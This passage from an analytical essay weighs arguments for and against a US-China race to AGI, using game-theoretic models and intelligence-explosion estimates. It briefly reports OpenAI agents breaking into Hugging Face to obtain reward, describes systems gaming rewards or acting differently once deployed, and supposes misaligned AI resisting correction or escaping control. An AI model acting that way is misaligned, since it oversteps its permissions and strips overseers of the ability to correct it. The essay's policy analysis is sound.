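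Once it is clear that the United States will win, Aschenbrenner would also offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepts limits on superintelligence. Chinese leaders might accept this if the only alternative were defeat. Amodei's offer is much less attractive to them, because the technology it provides would help bring down their government. The entente can work only if the democracies stay united, their lead is obvious, and the autocracies cannot produce the same benefits themselves a year or two later.

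Amodei has since restated the plan with more emphasis on its dangers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he argued that export controls were essential if the United States and its allies were to lead alone. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described the arrival of powerful AI as a turbulent rite of passage and doubted that existing political systems were mature enough to handle it. According to The Decoder, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This limits the stick, since a democracy could not copy every use its enemies made of AI. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, and he was right in that Amodei kept the plan, though he added a condition to it. In September 2026 Amodei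 also called for pacing, a deliberate limit on the speed of frontier development.

Some people in the risk community don't accept that this is a safety strategy. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". He considers it contrary to American security interests. In another post, he describes a community increasingly split into two camps, one of which wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it thinks somebody will build it anyway.

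### What the lead is for

Advocates of reaching AGI first argue that a large lead would give the leader time for safety work. Aschenbrenner thinks the worst danger comes from a close race, in which each side rushes through the intelligence explosion for fear that the other will finish first. A leader that was two years ahead could pause for six months to make sure its systems were safe, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, and still finish well ahead. Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. If the lead were only two months, the same pause would put the leader four months behind.

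He thinks an agreement to go slowly, which might seem an easier way to get the same time, would collapse. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he argues, because each superpower had thousands of warheads, so a cheat would have gained little by secretly building some more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a cheat could gain everything, so he concludes that a treaty has to wait until one side has clearly won. The argument is consistent, but it depends on such a short lead being decisive. If the lead is worth less than he thinks, cheating is less tempting and a treaty is easier to keep.

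Theft could eliminate the lead and the time for caution that it provides. A rival that stole a finished model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could start its own intelligence explosion the same week. *Summary of Situational Awareness* says that American safety work is mostly irrelevant if others can steal the weights. Someone who worries only about loss of control therefore has a reason to want guards, counterintelligence and export controls, and may start to sound much like a defence hawk. Defence hawks have also moved toward safety concerns. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" with which the free world would win the AGI race and avert the existential risks that remain for the winner.

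The plan also assumes that researchers can learn to control superintelligence before rivals catch up. Aschenbrenner calls the safety risks "manageable". If learning to control it takes ten years, a two-year lead mainly determines which country loses control first.

Even if the problem is easier than that, America would need its lead both for military superiority and for time to be cautious, and it can't use the same months for both. Aschenbrenner estimates that a two-year lead is worth about twenty years of ordinary military progress, roughly the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. A six-month pause would give up a quarter of that lead. If the remaining eighteen months are still plenty, the race was less desperate than he suggests, and if they aren't, no president will want to pause. Hurrying to build the lead also brings the dangerous period closer, which leaves safety researchers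 less time to prepare.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges how hard the choice would be. He imagines officials during the intelligence explosion who see ambiguous safety results and consider delaying the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He offers no rule for deciding. Officials who don't know how long their lead is will find it very hard to give up any of it for safety.

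Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety's effect on the race is too small to matter and might even be positive. This seems a good answer to people who oppose ordinary safety rules in order to beat China, but it is less convincing for a six-month halt during an intelligence explosion. If AI were improving at ten times its old rate, six months would amount to five years of progress at the old pace.

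A better reply is that the United States could gain a lead without hurrying, by keeping spies out of its labs and advanced chips out of China. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both emphasize such measures, and this is where AGI realism differs most from simple acceleration. But China would still see the chip controls as hostile and might redouble its efforts. A lead over China is also of little use for safety if American companies are racing each other, because any company that paused would fall behind the others. Aschenbrenner says Western labs would have to coordinate to use the lead for safety, and he doubts they would do so on their own.

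### A state project or protected companies

Advocates of reaching AGI first disagree about who should build it. Aschenbrenner wants the state in charge because he thinks no private company can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. Researchers would need strict vetting and constant monitoring, and the data centres would need protection from attack. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, makes the very strong claim that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". The report, which followed a year of work on how a national project might be set up and secured, also warns that such a project wouldn't be easy.

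Others would leave the work to private companies and have the government support them with export controls, electricity, defence contracts and help against spies. Amodei's entente fits this approach better. Governments would control the supply chain and form the alliance, while firms such as his own, Anthropic, kept building the models. The Decoder notes that Anthropic has a Pentagon contract worth $200 million. The government would have less to do under this approach, which is an advantage because Aschenbrenner himself is not confident that a state project would be competent. But companies would carry more responsibility, because they would have to resist professional spies and hold back when a competitor did not.

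The two models could look alike in practice, since Aschenbrenner's project might also consist of private firms under contract. They differ mainly in who gives the orders. Aschenbrenner thinks a chief executive in sole control of superintelligence could overthrow the government, and he compares this to giving Elon Musk command of the nuclear arsenal. He trusts the state more because courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries. Yet he also expects superintelligence to make armies of perfectly obedient machines possible, which would remove the check that generals provide. Amodei raised a similar worry in his 2026 essay about too few "fingers on the button". His condition that democracies must not use AI to become like autocracies is meant to prevent such a concentration of power, but in a state project the president would have to enforce it against himself.

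## The argument that AGI is too dangerous to race for

Some of the most thorough critics of racing accept nearly everything that advocates say about the power of AGI. Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' premises and try to show that whatever makes a race look necessary also makes it disastrous. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise grant the advocates' assumptions about timing, dominance and the rival's intentions for most of their case, and argue that racing is still against a country's own interest.

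### Defeat, war and loss of control

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues named three dangers of a race: defeat, war and loss of control. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races.

At most one country can win a race to AGI, and people who recommend racing can easily overlook the risk of losing when they expect to win. If China isn't racing yet and an American crash programme persuades it to start, the United States will have created the risk of losing that it wanted to avoid. Advocates answer that America has a lead and can protect it. Katzke and Futerman think protecting the lead is itself dangerous. If Chinese spies can get into the project, the United States loses its lead, but if security keeps them out, China may see force as the only way left to stop the project.

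According to Katzke and Futerman, a front-runner would avoid a serious risk of attack by its rival in only three cases. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the front-runner would have no need to hurry. The front-runner might hide its progress, but data centres, electricity use and supply chains are hard to conceal. Or the rival might believe it could still win, which would require a race so close that nobody had time for caution. This list omits a rival that knows it is losing but does nothing because it fears nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman reply that such a rival might expect a limited attack, with malware or conventional weapons, not to escalate.

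Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Officials might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it was too late, and a strike might not destroy the programme. They also doubt that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Some strategists hope the threat of sabotage would deter both sides from racing.

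A race could also start a war that nobody intended. AI that could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers would make nuclear powers doubt that they could retaliate after a first strike. A weaker state might then hand launch decisions to a machine, and Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear arsenals even from superintelligence. Even if he is right, a government that wrongly believed its missiles were vulnerable could still fire them too early.

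Sarah Kreps, also a political scientist, argues instead that faster development could make the world more stable. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she writes that the danger comes largely from the long and ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development already leads companies to cut corners. A shorter period of uncertainty may be safer, all else being equal, but speed would also leave less time to make the systems safe. AGI also might not end the uncertainty, because each government would still have to guess what the other's system could do.

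The third danger, loss of control, has no real precedent in earlier arms races. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for results that stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite this incident as evidence that current systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward. Developers also learn little from training about why a system behaves well, so it may behave differently once it is in use. Since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, a system with slightly wrong goals could have good reason to resist correction.

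Nobody knows how likely this is. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues use, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That figure is high, but such AI might not be superintelligent, and it could fail to gain power.

Katzke and Futerman avoid estimating the probability of losing control. They argue that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that country's survival. This is hard to deny. They add that a decisive advantage makes loss of control more likely, because the system would probably have to improve extremely fast to get that far ahead of every other army and AI. Methods that controlled last month's version might fail on this month's, and nobody would have time to invent new ones. This second argument wouldn't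 apply to a country that built up its advantage slowly, but Katzke and Futerman think its rivals would then have time to copy the technology or attack. Aschenbrenner can't easily assume slow progress, because his case for racing relies on an intelligence explosion.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, doubts that any country could win the race to AGI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he writes that AGI will "absorb and seek power rather than grant it". He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he considers superhuman AGI inherently uncontrollable because people could neither understand nor predict it. He wants governments to cap the computing power used for AI and to encourage "Tool AI", which can be very capable but doesn't combine all three properties.

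If Aguirre is right, winning a race would gain a country nothing, so there are no benefits to weigh against the risks. His argument gives good reasons to expect trouble, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible, and people already control some systems that they can't fully predict. The case against racing can rest on a much weaker claim, however. A government that put the chance of losing control at 20% could reject a race for much the same reasons as one that put it at 100%.

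### What solving alignment would leave undone

Many advocates of racing accept that misaligned AGI would be catastrophic but expect researchers to solve alignment in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this would remove only one of five catastrophic risks. They count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Four risks would remain. A group could use a perfectly obedient AGI to seize power. A rival could start a preventive war. A series of disruptions could weaken societies until they collapsed. Competition could also lead people to hand over one decision after another to obedient machines, until humans no longer governed anything important.

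If each of the five risks had an independent 4% chance of happening, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%, and solving alignment would reduce it only to 15%. These figures are illustrative, and the real risks are unlikely to be equally likely or independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that reducing one risk may even increase another, because AGI that is easy to control may also be easier to misuse.

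Katzke and Futerman are especially worried that the winner would misuse the technology. They share Aschenbrenner's fear that whoever controlled a superintelligence could stage a coup, but they think a state project would be dangerous too. They suggest that preventing a coup would require the system to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders. Working out those principles takes lawyers and political philosophers as well as engineers, and a secret crash programme would give them little time and allow no public debate. An American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

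*Against racing to AGI* argues that better AI may speed up alignment research, but won't speed up legislatures, treaty negotiations or changes in public opinion as much. Governments and the public have to deal with the other four risks, and a race gives them less time to do it.

Advocates of racing reply that slowing AI down would slow safety research too, because safety researchers need powerful AI to study and may need its help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this. They respond with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable AI a developer can handle safely with the most capable AI it has built. Tests can warn a developer that its AI is about to become more capable than it can safely handle. The warning is useful only if the developer can then stop, and in a race it may feel that it can't. Much safety research consists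 of such tests, so a race reduces the value of the research that is supposed to make racing safe.

They also point out that a race shortens the time researchers have with each generation of AI. If development goes twice as fast, researchers get better models sooner, but they have half as long to study each one, or to use its help, before a more dangerous one replaces it. A leader could compensate by putting far more people and chips into safety, which is how Aschenbrenner hopes to use part of an American lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to draw people and chips into making AI more capable instead.

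### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Despite these dangers, a government might still have reason to race if its rival does. Game theorists distinguish two situations that look similar. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A promise not to race is worthless there, because each side would gain by breaking it even if the other kept its word. In an assurance game, each side's preferred outcome is that neither races, but it will race if it expects the other to. Two governments in that position can both hold back without regretting it if they trust each other enough.

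Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the advocates' view as a prisoner's dilemma. They give each country 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. After setting out the dangers, they lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1.

With the lower score, the race is worse for everyone, but no country has a reason to stop, because it still gets 4 instead of 3 by racing alone and 1 instead of 0 by joining a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the numbers only rank the outcomes and leave out the possibility that a catastrophe would be worse than a rival's victory. If it were bad enough to push the score for a mutual race below 0, a country would do better to hold back once it knew that its rival was racing, but it would still want to race alone. This is the game of chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it won't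 give way. Their main argument against racing is that a country's own behaviour affects whether its rival races, which can't be shown in a table where both choose at the same moment.

Katzke and Futerman treat the situation as an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They give each country 10 points for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind. A country should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine. They conclude that an agreement could work even if inspectors missed a good deal, which follows from the point values, though these are invented.

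The two papers differ mostly on what a lone winner gains. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security and have little desire for empire, so winning gives them little more than joint restraint would. A government that wanted to rule the world, or thought its rival did, would value the outcomes differently.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States holds back. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead, because that is the smaller risk. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, took the opposite view when his colleagues wondered whether an atomic explosion might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better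 to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Few governments are likely to reason as Compton did. A believable agreement would help even if they don't, because it would lower the chance that China builds superintelligence while the United States holds back.

Other models also produce conflicting results. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, found that acceleration is the dominant strategy under most realistic settings, according to an AI-written summary in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion because it assumes that shared investment in safety becomes more valuable as more developers join. With suitable rules, cooperation could then be a developer's better choice whatever the others do. Much of the disagreement comes from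 the modellers' assumptions about the gains and risks.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race, which is also one of the simplest. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

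A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. People who describe AI development as a race with China are asking governments to see China as a rival with a high e.

The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution gains as much as the full difference in skill between the worst and best possible teams when μ is 1, and half that difference when μ is 2.

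Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. They do this for three cases, which differ in what the teams know about one another. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
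|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when success depends more on skill than on risk-taking. More competitors usually make it more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the 50% in the first row becomes 80%.

The surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when the teams know each other's abilities. A team that doesn't know how it ranks can't tell whether skipping precautions would change the outcome, but it does know that if it was going to win anyway, skipping them would only make disaster more likely. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader can work out exactly how many precautions it can take and still win. It takes full precautions if it is far ahead of the second team but drops most of them if it is only slightly ahead, so close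 races are more dangerous.

Complete ignorance is always the safest of the three cases in this model, but partial secrecy can be riskier than full openness. In the second row of the table, the risk falls from 56% to 42% when teams learn one another's abilities. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes agreements harder to reach. Kreps worries that states will misjudge each other and go to war, a danger the model leaves out. Intelligence about a rival could therefore make war less likely but also lead a team to train its AI less carefully.

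The model assumes that precautions slow a team down, so it can't show that they do. It also counts a disaster as no worse than the worst possible defeat (e = 1), which many people would reject if the disaster were human extinction.

### An illustrative race between two states

This smaller example treats catastrophe and defeat separately, using numbers invented for illustration. Two equally matched states each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth D to a state, losing is worth −D, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If both hold back, each gets D/2 from slower and safer development. The chance of catastrophe is p if both race, r if only one does, and q if neither does.

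A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the gains and losses cancel out and only the danger remains. The value of each outcome to a state is then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | (1 − q)D/2 − qC | −(1 − r)D − rC |
| **State races** | (1 − r)D − rC | −pC |

Suppose the rival races. Racing is the better reply if −pC is greater than −(1 − r)D − rC, which means that

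p < r + (1 − r)D/C.

A state will therefore accept a risk of catastrophe up to the risk its rival creates anyway, r, plus an extra amount that depends on how bad defeat (D) is compared with catastrophe (C). If r is 5% and C is 500, the state accepts a risk of up to 24% when D is 100, but only 6.9% when D is 10.

Now suppose the rival holds back. With D = 100, C = 500 and q = 0.01, joint restraint is worth 44.5, and racing alone is worth 100 − 600r. Racing alone is therefore the better choice only if r is below about 9%. Together the two conditions determine which game the states are playing:

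| r | p | Both hold back | Race alone | Left behind | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 44.5 | 70 | −120 | −100 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 44.5 | −20 | −180 | −150 | Assurance game |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 44.5 | −20 | −180 | −200 | Restraint is always better |

In the first row, a state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (70 rather than 44.5) or races (−100 rather than −120). Both states therefore race, and both end up far worse off than if neither had. In the second row, racing alone is too dangerous to be worth it, but a state would still rather race than be left behind. It should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 32% chance that its rival will hold back too. In the last row, a mutual race is so dangerous that even defeat is preferable, and a state should hold back whatever its rival does.

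If r were 0.05 and p were 0.30, the states would be in a game of chicken. Each would still gain by racing alone but would do worse in a mutual race than by giving way, so each would try to appear too committed to stop.

The most important risk here is r, the danger when only one state races. AGI realists expect it to be low, because a careful leader with a long head start could take its time. Katzke and Futerman expect it to be high, because a decisive advantage requires AI to improve too fast for anyone to control. So two officials who agree that a mutual race would be terribly dangerous could still disagree about whether America should race alone.

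The example also shows how belief in AGI could fuel a race without any change in the technology. Suppose D in the first row is 10, as it might be for an official who sees AI as one important industry among several. Racing alone is worth −15.5 and joint restraint about 0. If the rival races, joining in is worth −100 and holding back −34.5. This official should hold back whatever the rival does. But an official who comes to believe that AGI brings lasting dominance, and so raises D to 100, faces a prisoner's dilemma even though the dangers are the same.

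Warnings of catastrophe don't necessarily undo this. Telling a government that AGI is far more powerful than it thought may raise both D and C, because a more powerful system would be a greater prize and could do more harm. If D goes from 10 to 100 while C goes from 50 to 500, D/C stays at one fifth and the tolerated risk stays at 24%. Every value in the table becomes ten times as large, so the best choice doesn't change. The government will think about AGI much more but be just as willing to race.

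Such a warning could even increase some listeners' incentive to race. Someone who already believes that AI could kill everyone has little room to raise C, so news that AI is more powerful than expected mostly raises D. A warning affects the choice more if it persuades officials that catastrophe is likely, above all that r is high, and that their own country's care would not be enough to prevent it.

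At the other extreme, a government considers defeat as bad as catastrophe. Then D equals C, the tolerated risk is 100%, and if its rival is racing, the government will race too unless catastrophe is certain. An article for the Lowy Institute describes a world in which losing sovereignty is worse than catastrophe, and concludes that mutually assured destruction would no longer deter anyone. It proposes changing the structure of the game.

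One way to do that is to make joint restraint more attractive. The example values it at 50, half the value of winning. If it were worth more than about 76 in the first row, neither state would want to race alone, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. States might achieve this by sharing the benefits of slower development or credibly promising not to use AI for conquest, even if nobody changed their mind about the risks.

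Better safety research can make catastrophe more likely by making states more willing to race. Suppose the two states start in the second row and trust each other enough to hold back, so the chance of catastrophe is 1%. New safety methods then cut r from 0.20 to 0.05 and p from 0.30 to 0.20. Each kind of race is now safer, but the states have moved to the first row, where both will race, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 20%. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a similar result from a model by Stafford and colleagues, in which investment in safety could increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

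One of the more appealing proposals from Rendall and colleagues is that countries share what they learn about alignment. They argue that no state gains if its rival loses control of its AI. There is a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing is clearly a good idea if both states are going to race anyway. But if fear is holding them back, sharing could make them feel safe enough to race, so they would also need an agreement not to.

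### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) get similar results from a more elaborate model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, and argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. They count winning as 1 and, in a winner-takes-all race, losing as 0. A state can pause, which makes its AI completely safe, or race, which gives it a better chance of winning but a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The model also includes how far ahead the leader is, how unpredictable the race is, and how much of the prize the loser misses.

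For two equally matched rivals in a fairly predictable, winner-takes-all race, the formulas imply that both will race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, where each will pause only if it expects the other to. Above 8.9 times, each will pause whatever the other does. If the race is twice as unpredictable, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the outcome. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

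On this scale, the catastrophe in the two-state example is a loss of 2 when D is 100 and 24.5 when D is 10. In the fairly predictable race, belief in lasting dominance would therefore turn a state that always pauses into one that pauses only if it trusts its rival.

Roussel and colleagues also find that a state far ahead pauses readily, since it will probably win anyway, while the state behind it may race in the hope of overtaking a cautious leader. The two-state example can't show this because its states are equals. In the fairly predictable, winner-takes-all contest, a state that is very far behind will race unless it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 4.2 times as bad as winning would be good. For a state level with its rival, the threshold is 1.6 times. America's lead might thus give it time for caution, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but also make China more reckless.

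The 15% is the weakest number in the model. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. Those researchers weren't estimating how much more dangerous a race would be than a pause. With a 5% risk from racing, a joint pause would be stable only if a catastrophe were at least 2.9 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 1.6 times.

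In the model, states that pause can still win, and if both pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. This supports developing superintelligence slowly and carefully more clearly than it supports a ban. Roussel and colleagues describe one variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their formulas, so the variable covers only uncertainty about who wins.

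The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and it is not fully independent of the other critics. Dung and Aguirre are among its seven authors, and Dung also co-wrote two of the other papers against racing. Aguirre and another author work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. None of this affects the algebra, but the overlap makes agreement among these papers weak evidence that their assumptions are right.

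### What the models leave out

In both the two-state example and the model by Roussel and colleagues, each government chooses once, at the same time. Real governments act in stages and watch each other. A state might hold back as long as the benefit of extra safety work outweighs the risk that its rival will get ahead, and then start to race. It could also change its rival's mind through what it builds or promises, which is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing is a mistake even if it would be the best response to a rival that was certain to race.

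The models also assume that both states know the risks and agree on them. In practice, each state will have its own estimates of p and r, probably influenced by companies with a commercial interest, and will have to guess the other's. An American president who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may race against a Chinese leader who thinks it is almost certain.

Treating each country as one player leaves out the companies that build the systems and the elections that decide who regulates them. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American ruling party that favours short-term policies over the country's long-term interest in order to keep power. They also expect that more competing states would make a stable pause harder, as more teams usually do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The models also don't let a state keep developing AI while spending more on safety, which many governments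 would probably prefer.

Both models also end as soon as one state has built the system. A loser that could steal it, copy it within a few months, or prevent the winner from using it would lose much less than D. As D falls, so does the risk worth taking to avoid coming second.

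## Would the first country to build AGI stay ahead?

The harm of coming second in a race to AGI depends on how long the winner would stay ahead and what it could do in that time. The United States built the atomic bomb first but kept its monopoly for only four years. In the letter quoted by the Lowy Institute, Dan Wang doubts that America could keep superintelligence to itself any better, unless it gave an immediately decisive advantage. But unlike the atomic bomb, AGI might help its owner invent other technologies.

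### From a few months' lead to dominance

The case for lasting dominance has four steps. Automated research makes AI progress much faster. A lead of a few months then amounts to years of progress. The leader turns its better AI into military power, and finally uses its power or wealth to stop others from catching up.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine how automating AI research could speed up AI progress. The group includes people from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

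Even millions of researchers might make slower and slower progress, because ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a number, r, to compare this growing difficulty with the growth of the research workforce. If r is below 1, the difficulty outweighs the added researchers and the boom fades. As long as r is above 1, the workforce grows fast enough to overcome the difficulty, and progress accelerates. The paper uses estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

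Now suppose the leader is four months ahead when its research speeds up tenfold. By the time its rival reaches the same point four months later, the leader is ahead by what would take 40 months at today's pace. The table continues this example, assuming that the boom lasts a year in each country and that progress then returns to its old pace. It measures progress in months at today's pace, starting from where the leader stood when its boom began.

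| Months since the leader's boom began | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 12 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| 16 | 124 | 120 | 4 |

The rival is never more than four months behind on the calendar. The leader keeps its full advantage for eight months, then loses nearly all of it over the next four. So a short lead can produce a very large but temporary advantage, which the leader has to use before the rival catches up.

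If the pace of progress keeps rising, the gap keeps growing, because it equals what the leader achieved in the last four months. At a hundred times today's pace, the gap would be more than 33 years of progress at today's rate. Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the Gulf War, in which the winning side's weapons were twenty to thirty years more advanced. At ten times today's pace, a country would need a two-year head start to get twenty years ahead. With a four-month head start, it would need sixty times today's pace.

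Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations, such as in cyberspace, into a decisive one. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to solve robotics and make great advances in other sciences within years, followed by an industrial explosion.

The first country to build AGI might stay ahead by attacking its rivals, cutting off their chips or refusing to sell them its best models. It might also outgrow them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* explains how. Today's economies grow roughly exponentially, so if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times the size. After AGI, growth rates might keep rising. The leading country would then grow faster than the others, and might eventually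 produce over 99% of the world's output.

The United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output. If every country got AGI at once and the others traded with one another, together they would outgrow the United States. Forethought concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it tried hard to. It would probably have to withhold its technology or keep other countries from trading with one another, and they would have good reason to resist.

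### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies report rapid increases in how much of their own work is automated. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. GPT-6 also still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

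Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out whether progress could already accelerate by itself, without any more chips or people. Their condition for such a self-sustaining acceleration is:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1.

They take the return to research to be 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate the effect of better algorithms at 6.5. The effect of capability on research therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

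They think each point raises engineers' productivity by less than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

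This is useful evidence against the claim that an intelligence explosion has already begun, but the margin is small. If the return to research were between 1.2 and 1.9, the range Chan and colleagues use for a closely related quantity, the threshold would fall to between 13% and 8%, so 9% could be enough. However, Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. They also think each new point on the index is worth more than it used to be. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them write that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

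A shortage of computing power could still prevent an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause one if research experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments have to grow that way. The largest training runs can also last three months or more, so a leader four months ahead might finish only one new model before its rival caught up, though it could keep improving an existing model in the meantime.

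Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding chips and AI agents will bring increasing waste and repetition, so progress will be closer to linear than explosive. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) derives a limit on how much intelligence can speed up research that still requires testing ideas by experiment.

Economic models can produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. But six years would give a rival a few months behind plenty of time to respond.

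### Theft and imitation

Rivals may not have to repeat the leader's research. They can steal a model's weights, train their own model on the answers of a better one (distillation), or download open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for anyone to use.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin writes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed from 12–14 months to about two or three, even as the United States tightened its export controls. He adds that some open models small enough to run on a phone now perform about as well as the best models of a year earlier. Graylin has spent 35 years in the technology business in both countries, but he gives no source for his figures on the gap.

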